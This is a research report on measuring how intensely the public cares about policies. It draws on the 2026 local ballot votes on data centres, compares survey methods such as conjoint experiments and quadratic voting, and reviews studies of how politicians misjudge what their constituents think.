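Half of the restrictive results banned or paused at least some construction, and nine were advisory. Many of the partial bans set a limit on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, which blocks the largest data centres but allows ordinary ones. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Projects that already had permits may still go ahead, because state laws often protect existing approvals.

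Confusion or caution cannot easily explain these results. Voters who are unsure about a measure often vote no, which may have reduced support for the gun laws. But on data centres, the side favouring restrictions won 27 times when it needed a yes vote and 13 times when it needed a no vote.

The margins were also wide. According to a Capital B story republished by Mother Jones, 77% of votes went against data centres. If local opinion had been evenly divided, opponents would have needed more than three times the supporters' turnout to get that result, on a day when most people were also voting for Congress or a governor. Intense opponents had a better chance of tilting smaller elections. In August, residents of Wrightstown, a village in Wisconsin, voted 1,033 to 151 against supporting a large data centre. Many told NBC 26 that the question was their main reason for voting (*Village of Wrightstown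 voters say 'no' to data center development*). Even there, an evenly divided village would have produced that result only if opponents were almost seven times as likely to vote as supporters.

In most of the places that voted, a majority of voters agreed with the objectors, though some local officials had not. In Wilmington, Ohio, officials rezoned land for a proposed $6 billion data centre, but residents collected signatures to force a vote, and voters rejected all four rezonings. This looks more like a council and a developer agreeing on a project that most voters did not want than like an intense minority defeating a shallow majority.

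Opponents say they won against much better-funded campaigns. Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigns against the projects, claims technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 nationwide. Mother Jones repeats the figure without a breakdown. If it is even roughly right, the industry got very little for its money on these measures.

### The exception in Harwood

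Harwood, North Dakota, is a town of fewer than 1,000 people outside Fargo. The company Applied Digital began building a large data centre there in September 2025, less than a month after residents first heard about it. A local group responded with a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large developments. The journalists Thornton and Ford report that the group gathered 91 signatures in three days, when it needed only 40.

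The measure lost by about 325 votes to 105, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report based on one in Business Insider. It won only about 14 more votes than the petition had signatures. An intense minority had easily put its question on the ballot, but few other voters agreed with it.

Voters had reasons to reject the measure even if they disliked data centres. It covered any large development and would not have stopped the data centre already under construction. The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed it, and the chamber warned of higher taxes. A councillor told Thornton and Ford that Applied Digital might try to remove its site from the town limits if the measure passed, which could have left residents living beside the data centre without its tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign, said the town's ballot wording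 was so unfavourable that "even I would've voted no". He also said that the chamber matched his group's mailings one for one.

### Who gets a question onto the ballot

The 41 votes do not come from a representative sample of American towns. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that citizens had petitioned for 31 of the 38 measures then known for the year. A petition needs organised opponents, and they have little reason to start one where they expect to lose, so the results mostly leave out places where residents welcome a data centre or have never thought about one.

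Organised campaigns sometimes fail to get a measure onto the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a campaign in Joplin, Missouri, that collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures it needed, and another in Independence, Missouri, that ended when a judge ruled that the law in question was not open to a referendum. An attempt to put a statewide limit before Ohio's voters needed 413,487 signatures and did not qualify. All 11 citizens' proposals on guns in 2024, seven of which would have expanded gun rights, also failed to reach the ballot, according to NBC Los Angeles' *There are no gun-related ballot measures initiated by voters in 2024* (2024). The Trace's *Only One State Will Have a Gun-Related Initiative on the Ballot* (2024) attributes these failures to understaffed signature drives, infighting and poor odds of winning, among other causes.

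Selection cannot fully explain the data-centre results, because officials themselves put some of the questions to voters. Boulder City, Nevada, asked its residents to allow data centres on one piece of land, and they refused. But selection probably made opposition look more widespread than it is in the country as a whole. In Ohio, the restrictive side won every vote, but only 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, according to an October poll reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

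Ohio also accounts for a large share of the total, with 21 of the restrictive results according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Cato describes all 21 as restrictions that passed, but Bonatesta's list shows 15 restrictions that passed and six proposals favourable to data centres that voters rejected. Several of the results came from the same town or county, so they are not 21 independent measures of opinion.

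These votes were also about buildings, and people's views on those may not predict their views on AI safety testing. A resident who wants to keep a data centre away from her house may have no opinion on whether AI companies should test their models for dangerous abilities, and someone who worries about those abilities may be happy to have the building and its tax revenue. A data centre also burdens neighbours who share a local government, whereas safety tests would burden a few companies.

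Americans could not settle a federal safety rule this way in any case, because the United States has no national referendum.

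## Which survey questions measure how much people care?

A federal safety rule has to pass a legislature, where it matters how much each side cares. Pollsters measure this mainly by asking people directly or by making them choose between things they want. According to Good Authority's explainer on issue importance, researchers have no universally accepted method. A good test of any method is whether people who score high on it later act differently from people who score low.

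### Naming a problem or choosing from a list

The most common direct measure is the most-important-problem question, which people answer in their own words, so it can pick up concerns that pollsters hadn't thought of. But *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2020) says that people often name issues they have read or heard a lot about, which may not be the ones that matter to them personally. In a 2017 British survey taken soon after three terrorist attacks, 13% of respondents named terrorism as the most important issue and 6% named health.

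Wlezien objects that people name an issue in response to this question only if it is both important and going badly. To estimate how much the answers depend on things going badly, he sorted American answers from 1973 to 2000 into economic, foreign and other problems, and compared them with two rough measures of how badly things were going: an index of leading economic indicators, and how much Americans disliked Russia. Together these accounted for about 73% of the variation over time in economic answers, nearly 60% in foreign ones and 68% in all the others. Changes in importance can explain at most the remaining variation, some of which is sampling error.

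Safety rules usually fall among the other problems, which fewer people named when the economy got worse, even if nothing about those problems had changed. Wlezien had only 28 years of data, and slow-moving trends can match one another partly by chance. But he also tested whether Congress followed public opinion on defence spending more closely in years when more people named defence, as it should have if the answers measured importance. He found no clear sign of this between 1973 and 1994, although the result came close to statistical significance after he removed the effects of the economy and Russia from the answers.

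Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that surveys get strikingly similar answers whether they ask about the most important "issue" or the most important "problem."

The "most important problem" question usually understates concern about risks that have yet to cause harm. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) tested a new version of the question after years in which few people had named global warming or the environment, and found more concern about both.

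A low score on this question is also weaker evidence of low concern than it seems. In surveys from October 2023 to May 2025, inflation was the most common answer, but only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents gave it, according to the Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*. The answers also don't show which side people are on, since someone who names guns may want more gun laws or fewer.

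Answers chosen from a list are easier to count, but people can choose only what the pollster has listed. A pick-one question also hides everything below first place. Suppose 1,000 voters see a list of ten issues. Fifty put pool safety first, and another 600 put it a close second to the economy. Pool safety scores 5% if voters can pick one issue, but at least 65% if they can pick three. However, a pick-three question counts a distant third choice as much as a first. If everybody chose three at random, each issue would score about 30%.

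*Measuring What Matters*, by Labour Together, a British think tank with links to the Labour Party, warns that small changes in wording can change the answers to prompted questions. It suggests checking for this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

Surveys can also show people two issues at a time and ask which matters more. *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions*, a preprint, proposes doing this repeatedly and using a statistical model to estimate each person's priorities. Ten issues make 45 pairs, so the model has to estimate the answers for pairs that a respondent never saw.

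### Ratings, strength of support and reasons for a vote

A rating question asks how important an issue is to the respondent personally. Pollsters can ask it about any issue, including those that nobody would name first. Its main weakness is that respondents can rate every issue as highly important. Hanretty and colleagues say that people are reluctant to call an issue unimportant when its presence in the survey suggests that it matters.

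Average importance ratings can differ little between issues. In the 2016 survey behind Leeper and Robison's conjoint experiment, respondents rated five issues from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), and the averages ranged only from 2.97 to 3.48. The lowest average was for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade treaty that the survey had to explain. It was only half a point below the average for taxes on the rich, although Leeper and Robison had told some respondents that the treaty was probably not relevant to them. Ratings also depend on the response options. When researchers changed these for some questions in a large 2008 election survey, significantly more people gave low ratings.

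People's ratings of how much they care about an issue tend to be too high. These ratings are more useful for comparing people than for comparing issues, because a mild tendency to rate everything highly matters less when everyone shares it.

Many polls instead ask whether people favour a policy strongly or only somewhat. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten 2024) studied a typical version, in which respondents say whether they favour or oppose a policy, and then whether they do so a great deal, moderately or a little. This adds one short question to an ordinary poll and records both which side a person takes and how strongly they feel.

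Answers to this version cluster at the ends of the scale. Most of the Americans who saw it said they strongly favoured making it harder to buy a gun, so their answers did not show which of them would do something about it. Some people may also choose the strongest answer because it is their party's position. This version, too, overstates how much people care, especially on partisan issues. Schuman and Presser's surveys on gun permits showed that the side with stronger feelings can be the side that does less.

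After an election, pollsters often ask whether an issue was a factor in someone's vote. This question asks people to explain their own decisions, which psychologists have found they are bad at because much of the process is unconscious. A voter may repeat a reason she heard during the campaign. Even a correct answer does not show that the issue changed her vote. If 40 of every 100 voters say that pool safety was a factor, but 38 of those 40 would have chosen the same candidate anyway, the issue decided only 2 votes in 100.

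The question therefore tends to exaggerate an issue's influence, although it can miss voters who were swayed without realising it. Asking whether people would vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on the issue is closer to what a legislator needs to know, though people often misjudge how they would vote.

### Does stated importance predict votes?

If importance ratings measure intensity well, people who rate an issue as important should give it more weight when they vote. Political scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether they do.

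Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, used questions that two American election surveys had introduced in 1979 and 1980 to measure how important issues were to voters. They found no evidence that voters gave more weight to the issues they called important.

In 1988 Krosnick argued that earlier studies had used faulty methods. Many had relied on each voter's own idea of where the candidates stood, and voters tend to assume that a candidate they like agrees with them. Krosnick instead used the average of where all respondents placed each candidate. In 8 of his 13 tests, an issue clearly predicted the vote better among people who rated it as important. But when he took account of voters' party and ideology, only 2 of the 13 results remained statistically significant.

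Both sets of results are hard to interpret. If someone became a Republican because of gun rights, taking account of party hides some of the issue's influence. If they adopted the party's view on guns after becoming a Republican, leaving party out exaggerates that influence.

Leeper and Robison's later tests, which took account of party, covered far more elections. Eight of the 48 tests gave clear results, compared with the two or three that chance alone would produce. Moving from the Democratic candidate's position on an issue to the Republican's raised the chance of voting Republican by about 5 percentage points more among people who gave the issue a high rating than among those who gave it a low rating. This difference averaged 17 points in the eight clear cases and 3 points in the other 40.

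Their experiment with invented candidates also found little evidence that importance ratings show how much an issue affects people's choices. They asked 743 people for their opinions and importance ratings, and about a week later asked them to choose between five pairs of candidates. People who rated an issue as important gave more weight than others to how close a candidate's position was to their own on taxing the rich, but less on sending troops to fight the Islamic State group. Neither difference was statistically clear, and the other three issues showed hardly any difference.

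Another study by Robison, *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?*, followed the same Americans through surveys in 2008 and 2009. It found little evidence that people learn where candidates stand on the issues they care about, which casts doubt on one explanation for why importance should matter.

Hill takes the other side, since his theory requires voters to differ in how intensely they care. In *Issues of Intensity Explain Vote Choice*, a chapter of his 2022 book, he reviews the dispute and uses the 2016 presidential election to argue that voters' issue preferences affect their choices in roughly the way his theory assumes. This evidence supports the theory, but the link between issue preferences and vote choice could be stronger in some elections than in others. Leeper and Robison's results also varied a great deal between issues and years.

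The evidence against ratings is stronger than the evidence against intensity. Because elections bundle issues together, even someone who cares deeply about one may have no way to vote on it. Ratings may better predict actions on a single issue, such as writing a letter. Researchers may also have been asking about the wrong issues. Leeper and Robison point out that priorities vary greatly from person to person, and that many respondents may have cared most about an issue the survey left out.

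### Issue publics that standard surveys miss

Ryan and Ehlinger considered earlier tests of Converse's idea unsatisfactory. The issue publics they found were small and specialised, which fits this last explanation. They conclude that researchers have underestimated how much opinions on issues matter in elections. If researchers ask everybody about the same ten issues, they could easily find that none matters much, even if most voters care deeply about some issue.

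Such groups might be small. In the Canadian survey of local issues, 45% of respondents named an issue they cared about. If each of them belonged to one of the 32 groups that Vanhooren and colleagues found, the average group would contain about 1.4% of the population. The groups Converse sketched in the 1960s were much larger, though his issues were national.

Groups of this size are hard to study with an ordinary poll. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 14 members of an average group. If ten of them opposed a rule and four favoured it, the group might still be evenly divided, because a random sample of 14 from an evenly divided group would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. A pollster would need to survey roughly 14,000 people to reach 200 members.

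Asking people to name an issue they care about is therefore a good way to discover that an issue public exists, but it doesn't measure the balance of opinion within that public well. Leeper and Robison suggest combining methods. A survey could ask each person which issues matter most to them, and then ask about the candidates' positions on those issues.

### Choosing between invented candidates

In a conjoint experiment, researchers infer what matters to people from their choices, without asking them to explain it. If voters regularly reject candidates who disagree with them about wind farms but forgive disagreement about road tolls, wind farms must matter more to them.

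Hanretty and colleagues used this method to compare 34 issues in the United Kingdom. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 6,070 people for the study in January 2018. Each respondent saw seven of the issues and chose from five specific policies on each. On relations with the European Union, for example, the options ranged from a closer relationship to leaving all its programmes. Respondents then saw three pairs of invented candidates, described only by their positions on three of those seven issues. For each pair, they could vote for either candidate or say "not sure".

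Measuring how much people care about an issue requires knowing each respondent's own position. Many conjoint studies report only whether a position helps or hurts a candidate on average. Suppose half of voters want the death penalty, half oppose it, and everyone votes on that issue alone. Supporting the death penalty would win as many votes as it lost, so its average effect would be zero even though the issue decided every vote.

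Hanretty and colleagues therefore estimated how much support a candidate lost by moving away from what each voter wanted. Their model places an issue's five policies along a line, with larger gaps between policies where disagreement cost candidates more support. They then calculated an importance score for the issue:

importance = Σ πₖ × πₗ × |ψₖ − ψₗ|

Here πₖ is the share of people who prefer policy k, ψₖ is that policy's place on the line, and the sum covers every pair of policies. The score is the average distance between the views of two people chosen at random.

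This makes the score depend on how evenly people are divided as well as on how much they care. If an issue has only two policies, one unit apart, and voters split 50 to 50, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A 70 to 30 split gives 0.42 and a 95 to 5 split gives 0.095, although voters punish disagreement just as heavily in all three cases.

In the British results, for example, voters heavily penalised candidates who took a very different position from theirs on private involvement in the National Health Service (NHS). Yet the issue ranked only 23rd of the 34, with a score of 0.41, because almost 80% of people wanted little or no private involvement and fewer than 5% wanted partial or full privatisation. Popular safety rules would score low for the same reason. A researcher studying a rule with 90% support should look at the penalty for disagreement and ignore the overall score.

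The death penalty scored highest in the conjoint experiment, at 0.85, just ahead of relations with the European Union at 0.84. The United Kingdom abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969, and hardly any politician campaigned on it in the 2017 election. Six months before the experiment, the same people had named the most important issue in their own words, and their answers covered only a few high-profile topics. A conjoint experiment can therefore identify an issue that would change how people vote if politicians started to disagree about it.

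The published scores combine the two sides of each issue, which seriously limits their use for studying intense minorities. Suppose 70% of voters favour pool fences and apply a penalty of 0.5 to a candidate who disagrees, while the other 30% oppose fences and apply a penalty of 3. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25. The score would look much the same if every voter applied a penalty of 1.25, but in that case the majority would win easily.

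Researchers can fix this by estimating separate penalties for supporters and opponents. Hanretty and colleagues did something similar for age, sex, education and attention to politics. They found, for instance, that older voters gave relatively more weight to nuclear weapons and social care. Dividing the sample this way requires more respondents, particularly when one side is small.

Hanretty and colleagues did not check their scores against what respondents later did. They cite marketing studies in which importance inferred from people's choices predicted real decisions better than self-reported importance. But their invented candidates had no party, record or personality, so respondents may have voted on issues they would ignore in a real election. In Leeper and Robison's experiment, which did include party, people were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their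 own party than one from the other party. The penalties are therefore better evidence of the relative importance of issues than of how many votes any issue would change.

The task is also harder than answering a rating question. Respondents with no educational qualifications were 13 percentage points more likely than graduates to answer "not sure". However, Hanretty and colleagues found almost the same gap in how often the two groups failed to answer the most-important-issue question, and issues with more complicated wording did not score noticeably lower.

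### Spending a budget of votes

A quadratic voting survey forces people to choose between issues more directly and gives each person a score on every issue. Respondents get a budget of credits to buy votes for or against policies. Casting n votes on one policy costs n² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second another 3 and the seventh another 13.

Suppose a survey covers ten issues and gives each person 100 credits. A gun owner who casts seven votes against a permit law uses 49 credits and has 51 left. He could cast seven votes on a second issue for another 49, then one vote on each of two more. Someone with mild opinions about everything could cast one vote on each of the ten issues for 10 credits, or three on each for 90. No one can cast more than ten votes on a single issue, because ten votes use all 100 credits.

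Each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, which is meant to make the number of votes proportional to how much a person cares. Suppose a woman cares about only two of the issues, in the ratio 4 to 3. If she values each vote by how much she cares about the issue and wants the most value from her 100 credits, her best choice is eight votes on one issue and six on the other, which takes 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If every vote took one credit, she would do best to put all 100 on her favourite issue, and researchers would learn nothing about the other. The method assumes that people treat the votes as if they counted, but votes in a survey decide nothing.

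Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether quadratic voting works better than ordinary scales. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 Americans from a panel designed to represent the population. Everyone gave opinions on the same ten policies, including gun control, a border wall with Mexico and a $15 minimum wage. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three methods: an ordinary scale of support, the same scale followed by an importance rating, or quadratic voting with 100 credits.

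The researchers then gave respondents chances to act. Everyone was entered in a lottery with 40 prizes of $100, and could promise part of a prize to one of four groups, which campaigned for or against gun control or immigration. In a second survey four months later, 1,569 of them could write comments for senators on real bills about abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers measured how much each person wrote. They were also told that another participant had given money both to a group that favoured immigration and to one that opposed gun control, and they could change a gift to that person. Most people agreed with one donation and disagreed with the other, so they had to decide which issue mattered more.

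The ordinary scale predicted behaviour reasonably well. People who felt strongly about gun control, on either side, gave more to groups that shared their view than people with milder opinions did. Adding importance ratings strengthened the link between answers and behaviour by at most about half, and the improvement could have been due to chance on all six measures of behaviour.

Quadratic voting improved on the ordinary scale more consistently. It was clearly better at predicting both kinds of donation. In the second survey, its link to the four measures was at least twice as strong as the ordinary scale's, though the smaller sample made those estimates less certain. The researchers could not establish in that survey that quadratic voting was better than ratings.

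Cavaillé and colleagues measured the link by comparing people at the two ends of each scale, which may explain part of the improvement. Many people chose the strongest answer on the ordinary scale, but few cast as many as seven votes on one issue, so the ends of the voting scale contained a more unusual group. Identifying that group is partly the purpose of the method. But they also found that random error grew along with the useful information, so the gain in reliability was small.

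Quadratic voting was particularly good at identifying people with something at stake. On the ordinary scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women. In the quadratic survey, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. Votes on gun control were similarly related to gun ownership. A poll on risk regulation can likewise show equally strong support among people who would pay for a rule and people who would not.

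The method also has drawbacks. Respondents first have to watch a 90-second video explaining it, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. An earlier study, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot et al., 2017), found no such difference in dropouts, and its pilot work suggested that people were comfortable answering about many issues this way. Answering took about as long as it did with the ordinary scale and importance ratings.

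Another problem is that everyone has the same budget. A man with one mild opinion and no others can spend all his credits on it, while a woman with strong views on all ten issues can cast only three votes on each. He would seem to care more than three times as much as she does. The number of votes an issue gets also depends on which other issues are on the list. If a survey added a second proposal on guns, for example, people might divide their credits between the two. Votes from different surveys are therefore hard to compare. Cavaillé and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied how the list affects the results.

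### Willingness to pay

The most literal way to measure intensity is to ask people how much they would pay to get what they want. Because the answers are in dollars, they can be compared with the cost of a rule. If households said they would each pay $200 a year for safer pools, a legislator could compare that with the $2,000 each owner would spend on a fence.

Survey questions about willingness to pay don't require anyone to hand over money, however. People can say "$200" as easily as they can tick "extremely important", so they may name sums they would never pay. Income also affects the answers. A cleaner who offers $50 may be giving up more than a surgeon who offers $500, yet each has one vote. For both reasons, these questions are a doubtful guide to whether an intense minority would outvote a majority.

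Real donations partly avoid the problem of empty promises. In Cavaillé and colleagues' lottery, respondents had about a 1% chance of winning, so promising $50 cost them 50 cents on average, a real but small sacrifice. Donations can understate how much people care, because people who care may leave the giving to others (the free-rider problem). Donation tasks are also expensive to run on more than one or two issues.

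Cavaillé and colleagues used donations mainly to check other methods, which is probably the best use of donations in a survey. A pollster could ask everyone for ratings or quadratic votes and offer a smaller group the chance to give real money. If the high scorers in that group gave no more than the others, the scores would be poor evidence of intensity.

### Comparing the methods

Identifying an intense minority takes more than one question, because a researcher needs to know which side people are on, how much each side cares, and whether those who say they care behave differently. The table is for surveys that also record each person's position on the policy.

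| Method | What it mainly measures | Main bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | What is in the news and going badly | Too low for risks that have not yet caused harm | Following public attention over time |
| Choose one from a list | First priorities | Too low for anything in second place | Finding the issue that dominates an election |
| Choose three from a list | Broad priorities | Too high for distant third choices | Comparing many issues quickly |
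| Importance rating | Personal importance, as people report it | Too high, because high ratings cost nothing | Comparing supporters with opponents of one policy |
| "Strongly" or "somewhat" | Side and strength of feeling together | Too high, especially on partisan issues | Adding some detail to a short poll |
| "Was this a factor in your vote?" | The reasons people give for a vote | Too high, because the issue may not have changed the vote | Learning how voters explain their choices |
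| Naming an issue one cares about | Membership of an issue public | Groups too small to measure accurately | Discovering issues that pollsters overlook |
| Conjoint experiment | Weight given to an issue when choosing a candidate | Too high if the profiles leave out party and other issues | Comparing how heavily each side punishes disagreement |
| Quadratic voting survey | Priorities within a fixed budget | High or low, depending on the other issues listed | Separating people who all say "strongly" |
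| Stated willingness to pay | Value in money | Too high when nobody has to pay, and higher for the rich | Comparing a rule's value with its cost |
| Real donation | Willingness to give up money | Too low, because one gift changes little | Checking whether other measures predict action |

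## What do letters, donations and other actions show that polls miss?

Of the survey methods in the previous section, only real donations require people to give something up. Outside surveys, people often give up time or money by writing to legislators, sitting through hearings or paying to join a group. These actions therefore come closer to measuring intensity than any rating does.

### How cost separates people who care from people who don't

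Suppose 1,000 residents have an opinion about their town's proposed pool-fence rule. Fifty of them value being heard at $100 each, 200 value it at $10 and the other 750 at $1. All 1,000 could tell a pollster that they feel strongly. Signing an online petition takes 50 cents' worth of time, so all 1,000 might sign. Writing a letter takes $5 worth, so only 250 people write one. Spending an evening at a public hearing takes $40 worth, so only the 50 who care most attend.

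In general, people act when acting is worth more to them than the time, effort and money it takes. The action doesn't show how much more. Someone who attends the hearing might value being heard at $41 or at $4,000. Actions that take little effort or money are therefore weak evidence of intensity. In Pew's January 2013 survey, for example, the two sides of the gun debate differed much less in signing petitions than in giving money. Silence is also weak evidence of indifference, because people who care may be free riding.

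### Who can afford to act

The same action costs some people more than others. Suppose 20 of the 50 most intense residents work evening shifts and would lose $120 in wages by attending the hearing, so they stay away. Sixty of the residents who value being heard at $10 are retired and live near the town hall, so attending takes only $5 worth of their time. The hearing now attracts 30 people who care a lot and 60 who care moderately. An official who assumed everyone there cared a lot would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

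Donations have a similar problem, because the same amount is a smaller sacrifice for a rich donor. The number of donors is better evidence of how many people care than the total donated. A committee with a few very rich backers, like some of the AI super PACs discussed later, may show only that those backers care.

Politicians can add to this bias. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) describes earlier experiments in which municipal politicians gave less weight to messages from people who seemed poor, because they assumed these people knew less about the issue.

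Organisations make it easier for people to act. As with gun permits, one side may therefore write more letters because it is better organised, even if the other side cares just as much. Large companies increasingly ask their employees to write to Congress about bills that affect the business. A telecommunications company's lobbyist, quoted by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, said this creates "a heightened sense of importance of an issue". His team could then tell a member of Congress how many of the company's workers lived in the district. Some workers may have written because they agreed with their employer, and others because they found it awkward to refuse.

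Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices ask for opinions as well as recording the ones that arrive. A count of contacts therefore partly reflects whom an office chose to ask.

### Do politicians know what their voters want?

Suppose a legislator receives 100 letters against pool fences. She may conclude that 100 people could vote against her over the issue, which is how an intense minority wins in Hill's theory. Or she may conclude that most of her constituents oppose fences, and the minority then wins because she misjudged its size.

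Such mistakes seem to be common. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared what American state politicians believed about their constituents with what those constituents told pollsters. In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron wrote to major-party candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, and about 1,800 (20.8%) replied. Each candidate estimated what percentage of people in the district would agree with each of several statements. Broockman and Skovron then calculated actual support from a national survey of 56,200 Americans that used nearly identical wording.

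| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 |

Politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and their largest error by far was on background checks. Republicans underestimated support for these checks by 42 points and Democrats by 32, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain the error. The error was also about 32 points among sitting legislators and among candidates in closely divided districts. Politicians in more supportive districts tended to give higher estimates, but most of these were still too low.

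One possible cause is that politicians hear more from conservatives. Broockman and Skovron used a 2008 survey that asked Americans whether they had contacted their member of the US House. In districts with a Republican member, 43% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats had done so. Republicans made up half the people in those districts but 62% of those who made contact. In districts with a Democratic member, the gap was much smaller, at 36% to 33%. Gun owners who belong to the NRA are especially active, and 46% of them say they have contacted an official about gun policy.

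Differences in who contacts politicians could account for a large part of a 36-point error in estimating support for background checks, but probably not all of it. Suppose a politician treats the people who contact her as a representative sample of her district. For 84% support to look like 48%, opponents would have to contact her at nearly six times the supporters' rate. In Schuman's 2011 survey, opponents of gun permits were 4.3 times as likely as supporters to have both written and given money, which would produce an error of about 29 points. In Pew's January 2013 survey, gun-rights supporters were only about twice as likely to have contacted an official, which would produce an error of about 11 points.

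Broockman and Skovron call their evidence on contact tentative, partly because they had no data on who contacts state politicians. Surveys from 1980 to 1992 did not show the same gap between Republicans and Democrats in contacting Congress, and older studies of politicians' perceptions did not find the same overestimation of the public's conservatism. Together, these findings fit the explanation that unequal contact skews politicians' perceptions, although the older studies had serious limitations.

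### What congressional staff make of a letter

Members of Congress rely on senior staff to read the mail and advise them how to vote. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors about their constituents' views on five policies. They received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the replies but employed 43% of senior staff.

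More than 80% of these staff said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. Yet 91% underestimated support for background checks, which ranged from 73% to 95% across states and districts. Even when they expected their boss to win by only two points, Republican staff misjudged that support by an estimated 43 points. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

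In follow-up interviews, staff said that offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database, sorted by issue and side. Staff often use these tallies when recommending how to vote on a bill. The tallies count only people who contacted the office, so staff have to guess what everyone else thinks.

In an experiment in the same survey, staff imagined receiving letters about a bill and judged how representative they were of constituents' opinions. The researchers randomly varied who had written the letters. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staff called the letters very or somewhat representative, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a non-profit citizens' group. Only 17 to 36 people saw each version, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, staff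 seem to have considered the company employees' letters the most representative, even though an employer may have organised them.

The researchers also tested whether campaign donations affected staff members' views. Half the staff saw four statements, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, about having developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had donated to their boss. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to admit to agreeing with the fifth. The group with the longer list agreed with 0.45 more statements on average, which implies that 45% of staff agreed with the fifth. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. Staff who did agree might also have been persuaded by the donor's argument, even without a donation.

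### Replications and challenges

The conservative error also appears outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, 45% of the target population. About four in five overestimated how conservative the public was. Immigration was an exception in Canada and Germany, where politicians thought the public more liberal than it was.

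These interviews cast doubt on contact with politicians as a general explanation. Pilet and colleagues asked citizens for their views on each policy and whether they had contacted a politician in the previous year. Except on pensions, people with conservative views were not consistently more likely to have made contact. Contact may matter more in the United States, or politicians elsewhere may hear from conservatives in ways the question did not cover, such as through business groups.

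Politicians also project their own opinions onto voters. Pereira, in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, found evidence that Swedish members of parliament do this and that they are exposed to some groups of voters more than others. In a study that Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024) re-examined, Furnas and LaPira estimated that unelected American elites with strong views on a policy misjudged public support by about ten points toward their own view.

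Survey questions may exaggerate politicians' errors about their constituents' views. In an experiment reported in *Beyond the Mean*, 788 Canadian municipal politicians estimated their constituents' average position on a left–right scale and also placed 20 tokens along it to show how residents were spread. The average position of the tokens had less than half the error of the direct estimate. But the experiment was about general ideology, so it does not show how much the token method would reduce a 36-point error on background checks.

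The ballot measures on background checks suggest that politicians may have been less wrong about guns than the polls imply. Their average estimate of 48% is closer to the 48% to 63% of voters who voted yes between 2014 and 2016 than to the 84% support in the polls. Some politicians may have been thinking about how people would vote after a campaign, although the question asked only how many would agree with the statement. That possibility cannot fully explain the errors, because Republican and Democratic candidates in the same districts gave different estimates.

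Matsusaka (2024) used referendum results instead of polls to measure opinion in each legislator's district. Across 4,094 votes by state legislators on 32 laws, legislators agreed with the district majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and legislators in competitive seats were not reliably more likely to agree with the majority. The published version, Matsusaka (2025), covers 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten states.

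These results challenge both the intensity explanation and the idea that letters mislead politicians, since each assumes that legislators are trying to please voters. If legislators mostly vote for what they believe in, neither matters much. But the data include only laws that legislatures passed and that citizens then forced to a referendum by collecting signatures, so they provide little evidence about popular bills that never passed. They also do not measure how strongly each side felt, so they do not rule out the shift before elections that Bouton and colleagues found on guns.

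In a field experiment that Broockman and Skovron describe, Butler and Nickerson gave legislators information about opinion in their districts. Those who received it voted more often with their district's majority, which suggests that at least some had misjudged their voters. The effect was larger among Republicans, whose errors in the 2014 survey were also larger.

### What staff thought about AI in April 2026

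In April 2026 Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, asked senior Capitol Hill staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the November elections. Only 6% chose artificial intelligence and data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy and 14% energy.

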